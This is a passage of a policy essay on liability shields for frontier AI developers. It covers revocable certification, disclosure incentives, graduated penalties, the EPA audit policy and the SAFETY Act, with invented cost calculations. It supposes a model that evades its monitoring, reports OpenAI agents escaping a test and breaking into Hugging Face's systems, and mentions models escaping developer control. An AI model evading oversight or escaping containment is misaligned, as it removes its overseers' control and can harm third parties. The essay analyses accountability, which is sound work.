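At least some governments can now get this oversight without offering a shield. Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). It requires annual audits and gives developers no liability protection in return, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. When California enacted SB 813 and a companion law on AI auditors in September, OpenAI backed both and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further in a June essay that the Assembly committee quotes, calling for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and the power to block the release of models that fail.

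Supporters of the shield can still argue that it would produce better oversight than a mandate. An Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and how good its internal controls are, but the act lets the developer write much of the safety framework it is audited against. Certification under Ball's proposal would require a heightened standard of care, which a legislature may be unable to define or unwilling to impose on everyone.

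Developers also still want protection. In *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, a news article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney, Ball describes a federal standard that would shield developers from most liability as the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to rally behind. Legislators could therefore trade protection for something, perhaps stricter duties in a law that would have passed anyway. This case is more modest than the original one, and it depends on whether the threat of revocation would make a developer disclose what it finds.

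### An invented calculation

Suppose that the developer in the invented case, having seen its unreleased model evade monitoring in March 2028, is deciding whether to tell its certifier. All the figures below are made up. Disclosure would cost the developer C, in repairs and a delayed release. If it hides the result, it faces a chance d that someone discovers the concealment. After discovery there is a chance r that it loses its future protection, which is worth F, and a chance q that it also loses its protection for past events, which is worth P. Leaving everything else aside, the developer gains by hiding the risk if

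C > d(rF + qP)

Suppose disclosure costs a developer $0.3 billion, the chance of discovery is 20%, and the chance of revocation after discovery is 30%. Suppose also that future protection is worth $3.6 billion and past protection $1.8 billion. If revocation is only prospective, the developer keeps its past protection, so q is zero. The expected loss from hiding is then 0.2 × 0.3 × $3.6 billion, or $0.216 billion. This is less than the $0.3 billion cost of disclosure, so the developer is financially better off hiding.

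Suppose that a developer caught hiding a risk always loses its past protection too, so that q is 1. The expected loss rises to 0.2 × ($1.08 billion + $1.8 billion), or $0.576 billion, and disclosure becomes the cheaper choice. With these figures, disclosure is cheaper whenever q is above about 23%. If q stayed at zero, the government would have to raise the chance of discovery to about 28%, or the chance of revocation after discovery to about 42%, to make disclosure cheaper.

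These figures assume that a developer keeps its certificate when it discloses a risk honestly. If disclosure itself brings a 30% chance of revocation, its expected cost rises to $1.38 billion ($0.3 billion plus 30% of $3.6 billion), and hiding the risk is again much cheaper. The chance of discovery would then have to reach about 48% before disclosure became the better choice, even if a developer caught hiding a risk were certain to lose its past protection. This is because a developer that discloses a risk is sure to come to the certifier's attention, while one that hides it will probably not be caught.

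| Invented scenario | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only future protection is at stake, and honest developers are safe | $0.3 billion | $0.216 billion | Hiding |
| Past protection is also lost, and honest developers are safe | $0.3 billion | $0.576 billion | Disclosing |
| Past protection is also lost, but honest disclosure brings a 30% chance of revocation | $1.38 billion | $0.576 billion | Hiding |
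| Past protection is also lost, and honest disclosure brings a 5% chance of revocation | $0.48 billion | $0.576 billion | Disclosing |

The formula uses a fixed chance of discovery, but discovery is more likely when P is large. Past protection is worth most when people have been hurt, and injured people hire lawyers who can demand internal documents. The threat to past protection is therefore stronger than it would appear from the average figures. A company that is close to bankruptcy or plans to leave the scheme, however, has little future protection to lose. The formula also omits a developer's option not to run the test, which a cautious lawyer might recommend if an honest report can cost $1.38 billion.

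### Conditions and terms

The simplest way to put past protection at risk is to build in a condition, such as Ball's exclusion for deceitful conduct. But Ball does not specify whom the developer must have deceived, or whether the deceit must concern the model that caused the harm. A clearer clause would deny a developer protection for any injury connected with a material safety finding that it knowingly withheld from its certifier. Whether a court would enforce the loss of protection depends partly on how clearly the clause warned the developer.

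Such a condition also makes the protection less valuable to honest developers. Ball wants to spare them from unpredictable juries, but after an accident someone has to decide whether a developer stayed silent to deceive or because it reasonably judged the finding unimportant. If a jury decides that in every case, much of the uncertainty returns. Requiring proof of actual knowledge would reduce the problem, but it would also let some careless developers keep their protection.

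If certificates had short terms, a certifier that doubted a developer could decline to renew its certificate instead of revoking it, and the developer would then have to show that it still qualified. Each renewal would also require the developer to answer the same questions again, so a developer that had withheld information earlier might have to either disclose it or lie outright.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further than a fixed term. It proposes that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Ball and Fathom's Bri Treece are among the paper's many authors, although authorship did not commit anyone to every claim. If a certificate assumed that the developer could monitor its models, the March test might end all or part of it at once. That would help the June victims only if the clause took effect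 when the assumption failed. If it took effect when the certifier found out, protection would continue until October, and the developer would have benefited from staying silent.

Short terms weaken the threat of revocation. Suppose the $3.6 billion of future protection comes from three remaining years worth $1.2 billion each. If certificates last only one year, a developer can lose at most $1.2 billion by revocation, and the threat to its future protection falls from $0.216 billion to $0.072 billion. The drafter can avoid this by making concealment a ground for refusing later certificates as well as for revoking the current one.

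### Penalties short of revocation

Revocation is so drastic that officials may never use it. A central argument of *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, is that a regulator whose only serious penalty is closing a business will be politically and morally unable to impose it in all but the worst cases, and that companies know this. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a pyramid of penalties. The regulator starts with persuasion and moves up through warnings and fines to suspension and finally revocation, but only as far as the company's behavior requires. Most cases should end in persuasion or a warning, because companies can see that the regulator is able to impose harsher penalties.

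A certifier could begin by sending a developer in breach a written notice with a deadline for repairs, then order extra audits at the developer's expense. It might next downgrade the developer's protection from Ball's full safe harbor to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The last two steps would be suspension for a fixed period and then permanent decertification.

A mild penalty can deter as effectively as a harsh one if officials are more willing to impose it. In the hypothetical calculation, a 90% chance of losing one year of protection costs the developer $1.08 billion on average, the same as a 30% chance of losing all three future years. The threat of losing one year is probably easier to believe, because a suspended developer can recover and its customers can plan for its return.

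The U.S. government already uses graduated penalties in its program for certifying electronic health record systems and other health software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) authorizes private bodies to certify the products. ONC can propose revoking a body's status as soon as it has reliable evidence of a "Type-1" violation. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, reserves this category for conduct that threatens the integrity of the program, such as fraud. For a lesser violation, ONC must first notify the body. It can propose revocation only if the body fails to respond in time, or cannot show that it committed no violation or has corrected it.

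ONC can review certified products and their developers' practices itself instead of relying entirely on the certifiers, according to ASTP/ONC's *Certification Program Oversight and Enforcement Fact Sheet* (2025). The program is also more lenient than Ball's framework toward the clients of a certifier that loses its authorization. Their products stay certified unless a Type-1 violation casts doubt on the certificates. An AI statute could copy this rule to make a certifier's license easier to revoke, but doing so would remove the pressure on developers to avoid lax certifiers.

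Graduated penalties have a weakness when the developer chooses and pays the certifier, an arrangement AI Frontiers objects to. A certifier that doesn't want to lose a client may keep issuing warnings. Supporters could respond by writing the next step into the statute. For instance, a second concealed finding within three years could lead to suspension whatever the certifier preferred, or the commission could take over the case.

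### Leniency for developers that report themselves

The calculation shows why a developer that comes forward needs better treatment than one that gets caught. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a policy on this, called *Incentives for Self-Policing* and usually known as the audit policy. The agency introduced it in 1995 and revised it in 2000. A company that finds its own violation and meets nine conditions pays none of the part of the civil penalty that reflects the seriousness of the violation. The main conditions are that the company:

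- found the violation through an audit or a systematic compliance program;
- found it voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required;
- disclosed it in writing within 21 days, before the government or an outside party would probably have found it;
- corrected it, normally within 60 days, and took steps to prevent a recurrence;
- had not committed the same or a closely related violation at the same site in the previous three years.

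The company must also cooperate with the EPA. If it meets every condition except systematic discovery, it still gets a 75% reduction. In either case the EPA can collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rules, so that a company that discloses its violation does not end up better off than one that complied all along. The agency generally will not recommend criminal prosecution of a company that comes forward in good faith.

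Suppose an AI statute adopted similar terms and the developer ran its test on March 10, 2028. It would have until March 31 to tell the certifier and, if the 60 days also ran from discovery, until May 9 to fix the problem. If it met both deadlines, it would keep its certificate. If it stayed silent and the test came to light in October, it would face the full range of penalties. This leniency might cut the chance of revocation after an honest report from 30% to 5%, which would lower the cost of disclosure to $0.48 billion. Disclosure would then be less expensive than hiding the test if developers that hide also risk losing past protection. If they risk only future protection, the expected cost of hiding is still just $0.216 billion, so leniency alone would not change the developer's decision.

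The EPA's policy concerns the agency's own penalties and does not stop injured people from suing. An AI statute that offers liability protection has to specify how a prompt report affects the developer's liability. It could let the developer keep its certificate for the future but still allow suits over any injury that the reported risk had already caused. This would be fairer to the victims, but developers would have less reason to report when someone had been hurt. Keeping the protection for those injuries would encourage more reports but leave the victims to bear their own losses.

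Two of the EPA's conditions would also fit AI badly. The EPA rewards only voluntary discoveries, but a certifier will usually require developers to test their models, so this condition would exclude most of what the tests find. The EPA also denies leniency for violations that caused serious actual harm or may have presented an imminent and substantial danger. A model that can evade its monitoring might well count as such a danger, and the developer would then have no reason to report the findings the certifier most needs. A drafter could drop the voluntary-discovery condition and limit the exclusion to violations that have already caused serious harm.

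## The case against granting protection at all

Opponents of a liability shield would object to it even with better penalties for breaking its terms, because a certifier or an official withdraws protection after something has gone wrong. By then, the victims may already have lost their right to sue. Opponents would leave ordinary liability in place and have any state that wants outside oversight of AI developers require it directly.

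Much of the case against granting protection comes from the fight over SB 813 in April 2025. The bill's opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, a coalition of three civil-society groups, and the Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, who earn their living from lawsuits. The Chamber and TechNet mostly objected to the bill's vague criteria and the lack of industry representatives among the certifiers. The coalition, the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected to the liability protection itself, and the committee's analysis sets out the argument at length.

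### Less reason to look for danger

Under negligence law, a company can be liable for failing to test its product properly. The first version of SB 813 would have removed this liability for certified developers. The committee expected them to do little more than their certifiers demanded, since they would have no financial reason to keep looking for new risks. It compared the bill with SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have set a minimum for developers' safety work, while SB 813's certificate would in practice have set a maximum.

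The committee pointed out that the exception for intentional misconduct gave a company that bought a certified model a reason not to examine it, because the company would lose its defense only if someone proved intent. Narrower shields have a similar problem. A clause that ends protection when a developer knowingly withholds a finding doesn't cover a developer that never ran the March test, because it has no finding to withhold. Ball's exclusions for recklessness and gross negligence might cover a developer that refused to test, but probably not one that tested too little.

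Supporters can answer that the certifier will prescribe the tests. That should work for familiar dangers, but the committee doubted that any certification process could anticipate every risk of a complex system that keeps learning. A better answer is that lawsuits also discourage developers from looking for risks. An alarming test result is some of the best evidence a plaintiff can have, and the developer's lawyers know it. Negligence law gives a developer reasons both to test and to avoid knowing what tests would show, and it isn't obvious which are stronger.

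### Certifiers that need clients

The committee also expected certifiers to lower their standards to win business. The bill's only penalty for a certifier's misconduct, however serious, was the loss of its designation. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry and sent the results to the attorney general, and the committee found little else in the bill that would help the attorney general oversee certifiers.

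The coalition thought that even this penalty would be hard to use. A certifier's plan was grounds for revocation only if it was "materially" misleading, and failure to follow the plan only if it was systematic. The bill also appeared to require the attorney general to designate at least one certifier, even if no applicant was good enough. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations could qualify. An attorney general who had one or two certifiers to choose from and had to keep at least one could not easily have threatened to close them down.

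The amendments of April 2025 partly addressed this by requiring the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules. Certifiers would have had to report on their boards, donors and revenue from certification, but the developers would still have been their clients.

Compulsory oversight has the same weakness, because a developer that must hire an assessor will also prefer an easy one. But a lax assessment does more damage under a liability shield, because it can defeat the victims' lawsuits as well as produce a bad report.

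### The drone and the airliner

The coalition illustrated the timing problem with an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. If a certifier had approved the system, the victims' families could not recover damages from the developer unless it had meant to shoot the plane down. That would hold even if the attorney general were already acting against the certifier and the certifier had begun to decertify the developer for breaking its safety guidelines.

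The law could suspend protection as soon as decertification proceedings begin. The developer would then lose its protection on an unproven accusation, and the families of victims of a crash the week before would still have no claim. Such a rule would not help the June victims in the invented case, because the hidden test did not come to light until October.

The coalition is right that revoking protection prospectively cannot help people who have already been injured. It also warned that commercial pressure could lead a developer to cut corners recklessly and rush an unsafe product to market. SB 813's first version would have protected that developer, but Ball's safe harbor would not, so this example is a weaker argument against a shield with built-in conditions.

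### Lawsuits also come after the harm

Supporters of a shield can reply that damages suits also come after the injury. The committee answered that companies expect to be sued and so spend money on testing and monitoring beforehand. But a developer that expects to lose a valuable certificate also has a reason to take care, so timing alone does not favor lawsuits. Lawsuits do, however, compensate victims, which the loss of future protection does not. They also cost the developer more when the harm is greater, while losing protection costs it about the same whether its model injured one person or a thousand.

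The second advantage disappears for the largest disasters. Suppose a developer worth $40 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $400 billion in damage. The expected harm is $400 million a year. The developer can lose no more than it has, so its own expected loss is $40 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend $100 million a year to remove the risk.

In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of its strict liability bill, the Future of Life Institute warns that a single failure could do more damage than any victim or insurer can absorb. Many developers could not absorb it either, in which case the victims would win a judgment that nobody could pay. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on liability alone. It is a reason to inspect models before release, which opponents of a liability shield can also support. It does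 not justify a shield, which would cut the developer's expected loss further.

### Proof without the developer's records

A right to sue is of little use to people who cannot prove their case. The evidence about how a developer designed, trained and tested its model is in the developer's files, and the Future of Life Institute calls proving negligence or defect an impossible burden for victims. It has drafted two model state bills meant to lighten that burden.

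The strict liability bill treats frontier development like blasting or storing explosives. It would apply to catastrophic harm, which it defines as any of the following, in a single event or over any 12 months:

- the death of at least 100 people;
- serious injury to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a developer pay for a disaster however careful it had been. Victims could bring class actions and would have six years from discovering their injury to sue. Illinois's SB 3444, which concerned disasters of roughly the same size, would have protected a developer that published its documents and was not reckless.

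If the June accident was large enough, the victims would have to prove only that the model caused the harm, so they would not need the March test. If the accident injured only twenty people, the bill would probably not apply. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so it could miss a dangerous model trained efficiently.

The other bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, has no such thresholds for harm. It declares that a frontier model is a product and its developer the manufacturer, which would settle one of the disputes that now push plaintiffs back to negligence claims. Victims would still have to show a defect. In deciding whether there was one, the court would consider the developer's testing, its monitoring and whether a human could have stopped the model in time. A developer that skipped the March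 test to avoid creating a damaging record would therefore risk having the missing test count against it.

Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs of model behavior for at least six years after a model's deployment or release. If a developer failed to produce relevant records, the court could infer that they would have hurt its case. This rule works best when a whole category of records is missing. If a developer hands over fifty test reports and leaves out the fifty-first, the omission may go unnoticed unless a former employee or another document reveals it. The duty also might not cover a model tested only in-house, since the six years run from deployment or release.

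### The Treasury's refusal and the bills in Congress

The Trump administration opposes liability exemptions for reasons close to the California committee's. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing on September 15, 2026, Representative Juan Vargas asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent what the administration was doing about AI safety. Bessent said the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", as Bracken reported, and urged both chambers not to give the labs "a blank check on liability". He repeated his opposition on CNBC the following week and added that the labs could slow down whenever they wanted (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).

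It is less clear what Bessent was refusing. He told the committee that the labs were asking for an exemption in return for slowing down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just published an essay proposing a slowdown, but in the passage Bracken quotes, he asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". That sounds like permission for competitors to coordinate, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid, and has little to do with suits by injured people. Bessent's description did have some basis, since OpenAI had supported the Illinois bill earlier in the year.

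Bessent did not discuss protection that a developer could lose. His main example was the July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said OpenAI's management was responsible. Ball would agree, because his shield excludes harm from a developer's own use of its models. Even so, supporters of a federal shield would now have to overcome the Treasury's opposition.

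Lawsuits can hold AI developers accountable only if the law allows such suits. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt existing American law covers agents that act against their developers' wishes. Eastland expects the policy to lead to conflicts over who pays (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026).

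Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is one attempt to close the gap. Trahan released it as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu reported that it concerns harm by developers' agents. The FRONTIER Act already proposes to require outside assessment of developers without giving them any protection. If Congress passed both, developers would be inspected before an accident and would be easier to sue after one.

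Other bills are narrower or broader in scope. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents under both criminal and civil law. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems generally and let private parties and attorneys general sue, according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *AI LEAD Act*.

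New rights to sue would not make courts act faster. LawAI, a legal research institute, told a group of senators that liability is a critical tool and that existing law will work well in some respects. It also warned that courts may respond slowly, because they can consider only the case in front of them, and that the law may penalize the wrong companies and leave some victims with nothing. Ball makes similar complaints, but LawAI presented them as reasons for Congress to act on AI liability, which Congress could do without protecting developers from lawsuits.

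### If nobody offers a reward

Without protection as a reward, a developer may turn the auditors away. The coalition replied that legislators should require oversight, as they do for other products that can cause substantial harm. Illinois has since done this. The Judiciary Committee suggested that a voluntary certificate might be reward enough, because customers and government purchasing officers would trust a certified model more.

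California's new law offers no shield, so it will test the committee's idea. The law is not yet in force, so nobody knows how many developers will hire an auditor under it. If few do, supporters of a shield will have a stronger argument, at least in states that cannot pass a mandate.

### Compliance as evidence

The Consumer Attorneys of California wanted courts to treat certification as they already treat other safety standards, which a company can cite in its defense and its victims can attack as too weak. Similarly, under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, compliance with a regulation or a voluntary standard "does not by itself defeat liability", though a court could still consider it.

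If compliance is only evidence, as it is under the law California enacted, the state has no protection to revoke. The June victims could use the certifier's withdrawal in December as further evidence, though perhaps it would be minor compared with the March test. A developer that relied on its certificate could not accuse the state of breaking a promise, because the state never promised that the certificate would win the case.

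The certificate is also worth less to an honest developer, because two juries could disagree about whether the same audit shows that the developer was careful. A developer deciding in 2028 whether to open its internal systems to an auditor would have to guess how a jury might interpret the results years later. Its lawyers might advise against the audit because plaintiffs could obtain the report.

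## The case for protection that stays in force for past conduct

A developer cannot make plans that depend on how a jury will later judge an audit or on liability protection that might disappear after an accident. Some supporters of liability protection therefore want withdrawal to be rare, to require narrow and well-defined misconduct, and to apply only to future conduct. The closest existing model is the SAFETY Act, a 2002 federal statute for companies that sell anti-terrorism technology. A product sold while the Act's protection is in force normally keeps that protection for as long as someone uses it.

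### What uncertain protection is worth

Developers buy insurance and raise money before anyone knows whether a model will hurt people. An insurer that sets a premium in January 2028 has to estimate what an accident in June would cost it. If the developer's protection holds, the courts dismiss most claims and the insurer mainly pays lawyers. But the insurer might have to pay the victims as well if the protection can be cancelled after the accident, with effect from March.

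Suppose there is a 1-in-50 chance each year of an accident that would cost the insurer $500 million without protection and $10 million with it. (These figures are invented.) The insurer's expected cost is $10 million a year if the developer has no protection and $200,000 if the protection is certain to hold. A 10% chance that the developer loses its protection after an accident raises the expected cost to about $1.2 million, and a 50% chance raises it to $5.1 million.

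So a fairly small risk of withdrawal multiplies the expected cost by six. But the developer still keeps about 90% of the savings that certain protection would bring, so it is an exaggeration to call revocable protection worthless. The bigger problem is that under a new statute nobody would know whether the chance of withdrawal was 10% or 50%. The chance would also be highest after a large accident, when officials are under the most pressure to act. A cautious insurer would base its premium on the higher figure, and an investor, who cannot inspect every internal test before buying shares, might assume the higher figure too.

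### Vague triggers and political pressure

The chance of losing protection is hardest to estimate when the grounds for withdrawal are vague. In a letter quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 813 lacked objective criteria. It asked what counted as "significant harm", one of the grounds for revoking a certifier, and what counted as "heightened care", the standard for developers. After an accident, almost any harm looks significant, and almost any skipped precaution looks like one a more careful company would have taken. In the invented case, the developer might reasonably have thought in March 2028 that testing an unreleased model could wait, but a certifier looking back in October, after people had been injured, would find that hard to accept.

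The civil-society coalition objected to the same phrase for the opposite reason, that the attorney general could not act over repeated harm that fell short of "significant". With a numerical threshold, both sides would at least know where the line was, but care is much harder to quantify. TechNet wanted California to build on the work of established standards bodies, which would help only with risks those bodies have already covered.

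An official can also use the threat of revoking protection to pressure a developer, without ever revoking it. Using the earlier figures, an official who can cancel only future protection has a $3.6 billion threat, which the developer can escape by leaving the scheme. If the official can also cancel protection for past conduct, the threat grows to $5.4 billion, and leaving does not remove the part that applies to past conduct. The official might use this threat to demand something unrelated to safety, a worry made more concrete by the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in 2026.

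Anthropic has proposed narrow limits on the government's power to block AI models. The limits appear in a confidential draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on October 16, 2026. They concern blocking models rather than withdrawing a liability shield, but they reflect a similar distrust of broad official discretion. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The expected harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and exceed $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of 50 people.

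Among federal agencies, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, and it would have to convince a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Evaluators registered with the department would have 72 hours to report such a risk after completing an assessment. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

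Critics compared the draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, which would let the secretary of commerce issue an emergency order directly. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Shakeel Hashim, writing in the publication Transformer, objected that it made models much harder to block and let evaluators certify themselves, with no licensing or standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

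An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies". Stanciuc reports that the company later told lawmakers it would rewrite the wording on preemption of state laws, which it called "not precise enough". That promise does not cover the limits on blocking models.

Requiring officials to petition a court would make it harder for them to threaten a developer over an unrelated dispute. A liability statute could borrow this idea by requiring a judge's approval before anyone cancels a certificate. The statute would then not need to guarantee protection for past conduct, since the judge could also decide whether to withdraw it. Developers and insurers would still have to guess how the judge would rule.

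### The SAFETY Act

Congress passed the SAFETY Act because it feared that companies would not sell useful anti-terrorism products if one attack could expose them to ruinous lawsuits. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the secretary of homeland security may "designate" a technology for protection. The criteria include whether the seller faces extraordinarily large potential liability and whether the product would probably stay off the market without protection. The protection applies only to claims arising from an act of terrorism, where someone else is the main wrongdoer, as in the customer misuse that Ball's shield covers.

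Designation caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the government requires it to carry. The Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) limit that amount to what insurers offer at a cost that does not unreasonably distort the product's price. Designation also rules out punitive damages and sends all claims to federal court. In the department's view, victims can sue only the seller, not its suppliers or customers.

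A seller can also apply for a stronger form of protection, called certification. The seller must supply safety and hazard analyses, and the department reviews the design and decides whether the product works as intended, matches the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. Certification creates a rebuttable presumption that the seller has the government contractor defense. If the defense succeeds, the seller pays the victims nothing. Courts developed it to shield companies that build equipment to federal specifications, and the SAFETY Act extends it to products that no government agency specified or bought.

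A designation lasts five to eight years, and normally five, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *FAQs*. Some companies wanted a minimum of ten years or no expiry. The department refused because threats and insurance markets change, but it stressed that expiry would affect only future sales. Suppose a company sells an airport scanner in 2028, its designation expires in 2033, and terrorists get a bomb past the scanner in 2040. The cap on the company's liability would still apply, because it sold the scanner while the designation was in force. Under a date-of-injury rule like SB 813's, the company would have no protection.

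Under the SAFETY Act, the Department of Homeland Security may even extend a designation's liability protection to products the company sold before receiving the designation, as long as the attack comes afterward.

Officials have wide discretion over who gets protection. The department rejected requests for an independent appeal, reasoning in part that a company denied protection could still sell its product. That discretion puts pressure on companies that want a designation or renewal, but officials cannot use it against products already sold.

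### Changes to a protected product

Sellers had less security under the department's interim rule of 2003. It ended protection automatically if a seller made a "significant modification" without approval, meaning a change that could significantly reduce the product's safety or effectiveness. Companies replied that a plaintiff's lawyer could point to a routine change years later and argue that protection had ended on the day of the change. The Public Contract Law Section of the American Bar Association objected that victims should not be able to remove a designation "after the fact".

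The lawyers' best point was that the seller's customers and suppliers also rely on the designation. A customer who bought a product partly because it was protected may not know about a change at the factory. The same would be true of a hospital that used a certified AI model under the first version of SB 813, which protected every defendant. If the developer hid a test from its certifier, it probably hid the test from the hospital too. This is a strong reason to keep protecting the hospital, but a statute could do that and still withdraw the developer's protection.

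In the preamble to its 2006 final rule, the Department of Homeland Security conceded that "undependable or uncertain liability protections" would not encourage companies to deploy the technology, and said it generally did not intend to attach conditions to designations. A seller now has to notify the department of a change that takes the product outside the description in its designation. The department can approve the change, ask for more information or tell the seller to make the product fit the description again. If the seller fails to do so, the department can announce that the designation does not cover the modified product. If the department does nothing for 60 days, the change counts as approved. No protection ends automatically or retroactively under this procedure.

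A court may still have to examine past changes to the product when a seller claims the contractor defense. The National Law Review reports department guidance that the defense requires a valid certification and no unapproved material changes. Victims could therefore argue that the failed product was no longer the one the department certified, and the seller would face some of the judgment in hindsight that the 2006 rule was supposed to prevent.

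It is unclear how much the old automatic-termination clause had discouraged companies. The department approved only six technologies in the program's first 16 months, but another 68 in roughly the next 14, an increase it credited to better procedures. All 74 approvals came while the clause was still in force, which is evidence against any claim that companies will not take part unless their protection is permanent. The department also acknowledged that if it encouraged more products, they might be less effective on average.

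The procedure for changes would fit frontier AI badly. If developers update their models almost weekly, as Ball says, several newer versions would usually appear before a 60-day review ended. An understaffed office would approve many updates by default. A drafter could describe the certified model broadly enough to cover most updates, but then the certificate might also cover a version much more dangerous than the one the certifier examined.

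The SAFETY Act's test designation, which is for promising prototypes, may suit AI better. It presumptively lasts no more than 36 months and covers only attacks during the stated period, and the department can end it at any time by notifying the seller. The Act reserves permanent protection for products with a record of working, or at least strong evidence that they will. A new frontier model often has neither, so the precedent for giving AI lasting protection is less clear. But even if the department ends a test designation, the seller keeps its protection for attacks that happened before then.

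### The exception for fraud

People who want stable protection usually make an exception for a company that obtained it by fraud, as does the SAFETY Act. Under the Act, victims can overcome the presumption in favor of a certified seller only by showing that the seller "acted fraudulently or with willful misconduct" in submitting information while the government was considering its product. The Department of Homeland Security's regulation made this harder by requiring clear and convincing evidence of a knowing and deliberate intent to deceive. Because this exception is built into the protection, victims can raise the fraud in their own lawsuit.

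The exception applies to the contractor defense that comes with certification, but the regulation has no matching exception for the cap that comes with designation. Victims who proved fraud might therefore win their case and still recover no more than the capped amount, unless a court found another reason to set the designation aside. The department may terminate a designation if the seller falsely certifies that it has the required insurance, but the cap still applies to earlier sales, whether or not the insurance exists. If there is none, the victims would have to collect from the seller's own assets.

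Suppose an AI statute copied the SAFETY Act's certification rule, and the developer in the invented case sold its product soon after receiving its certificate in January 2028. The developer ran the alarming test in March, when the government was no longer considering its application. Keeping quiet about the test would not count as fraud in the application, so the June victims would lose even if they could prove that the developer hid it on purpose. If the developer had run the test in December 2027 and left it out of its safety analyses, the victims would have a chance. They would need to compare the test with what the developer told the government, but the department treats SAFETY Act applications as confidential, including the fact that a company has applied. They would also need to get both documents before a judge dismissed the case, since the certificate alone creates a presumption of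 dismissal.

A fraud exception only slightly weakens the business case for stable protection. A developer controls whether it lies, so an honest one has almost no chance of losing protection, and an insurer can investigate a developer's honesty more easily than it can predict how an official will react after a disaster. But anyone who accepts the exception accepts that a developer can lose protection for an accident that has already happened, so the remaining dispute is mostly about what counts as fraud. Ball's exclusion for deceitful conduct could cover the silence in March, but the SAFETY Act's wording would not.

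A drafter could narrow the gap by requiring developers to sign a statement every three months that they have reported all material safety findings. If the first statement were due on March 31, 2028, the developer would have to disclose the test or make a false statement more than two months before the June injuries. Supporters of stable protection could accept this as a rule against lying, but they would want a tight definition of "material". Otherwise, a court would decide after the accident whether the test was material, and both the executive who signed in March and the developer would face the hindsight that the Chamber of Commerce complained about.

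## Whether protection for past conduct can be taken back

Even if everyone agreed that the developer in the invented case should pay the June 2028 victims, someone would need the legal power to remove its protection. A legislature could repeal the shield, an agency could revoke the certificate, or a court hearing the victims' lawsuit could find that the developer had failed to meet a condition in the original grant. Repeal and revocation raise the problem of retroactivity because they may change the legal consequences of past events, whereas a court enforcing an existing condition doesn't change the law.

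### Conditions in the original grant

Suppose the statute that created the shield took effect in 2027 and denied protection to any developer that knowingly withheld a material safety finding from its certifier. When the victims sue in February 2029, the judge examines the developer's failure to report the finding in March 2028, as judges examine past events in every lawsuit. The condition was in force on all six dates, including the day the developer withheld the finding.

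If the legislature adds the condition in July 2028, after the injuries, the developer can object that no such rule existed when it did not report the test. The objection would be weaker if the legislature had added the condition in April, because the developer could still have reported the test before anyone got hurt.

A condition included in the original protection can still fail if it is vague, because a court may read it narrowly to avoid surprising the developer. The statute also has to specify whether victims may prove the concealment or whether only the body that the developer deceived may do so.

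### A repeal that does not mention the past

Now suppose the statute has no such condition. The test comes to light in October, and in December Congress repeals the shield, stating only that the repeal takes effect on enactment. Can the June victims rely on the repeal when they sue in February?

Probably not. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Landgraf had suffered harassment at work that federal law already prohibited, but the law gave her no right to damages. Congress created one in 1991, and she asked the courts to apply it to her case. The Court's test has two steps:

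1. If Congress has expressly stated which events the new law covers, courts follow that statement.
2. If it has not, courts ask whether the law would impair rights that people had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or impose new duties for completed transactions. If so, they presume that the law does not reach the past unless Congress clearly intended it to.

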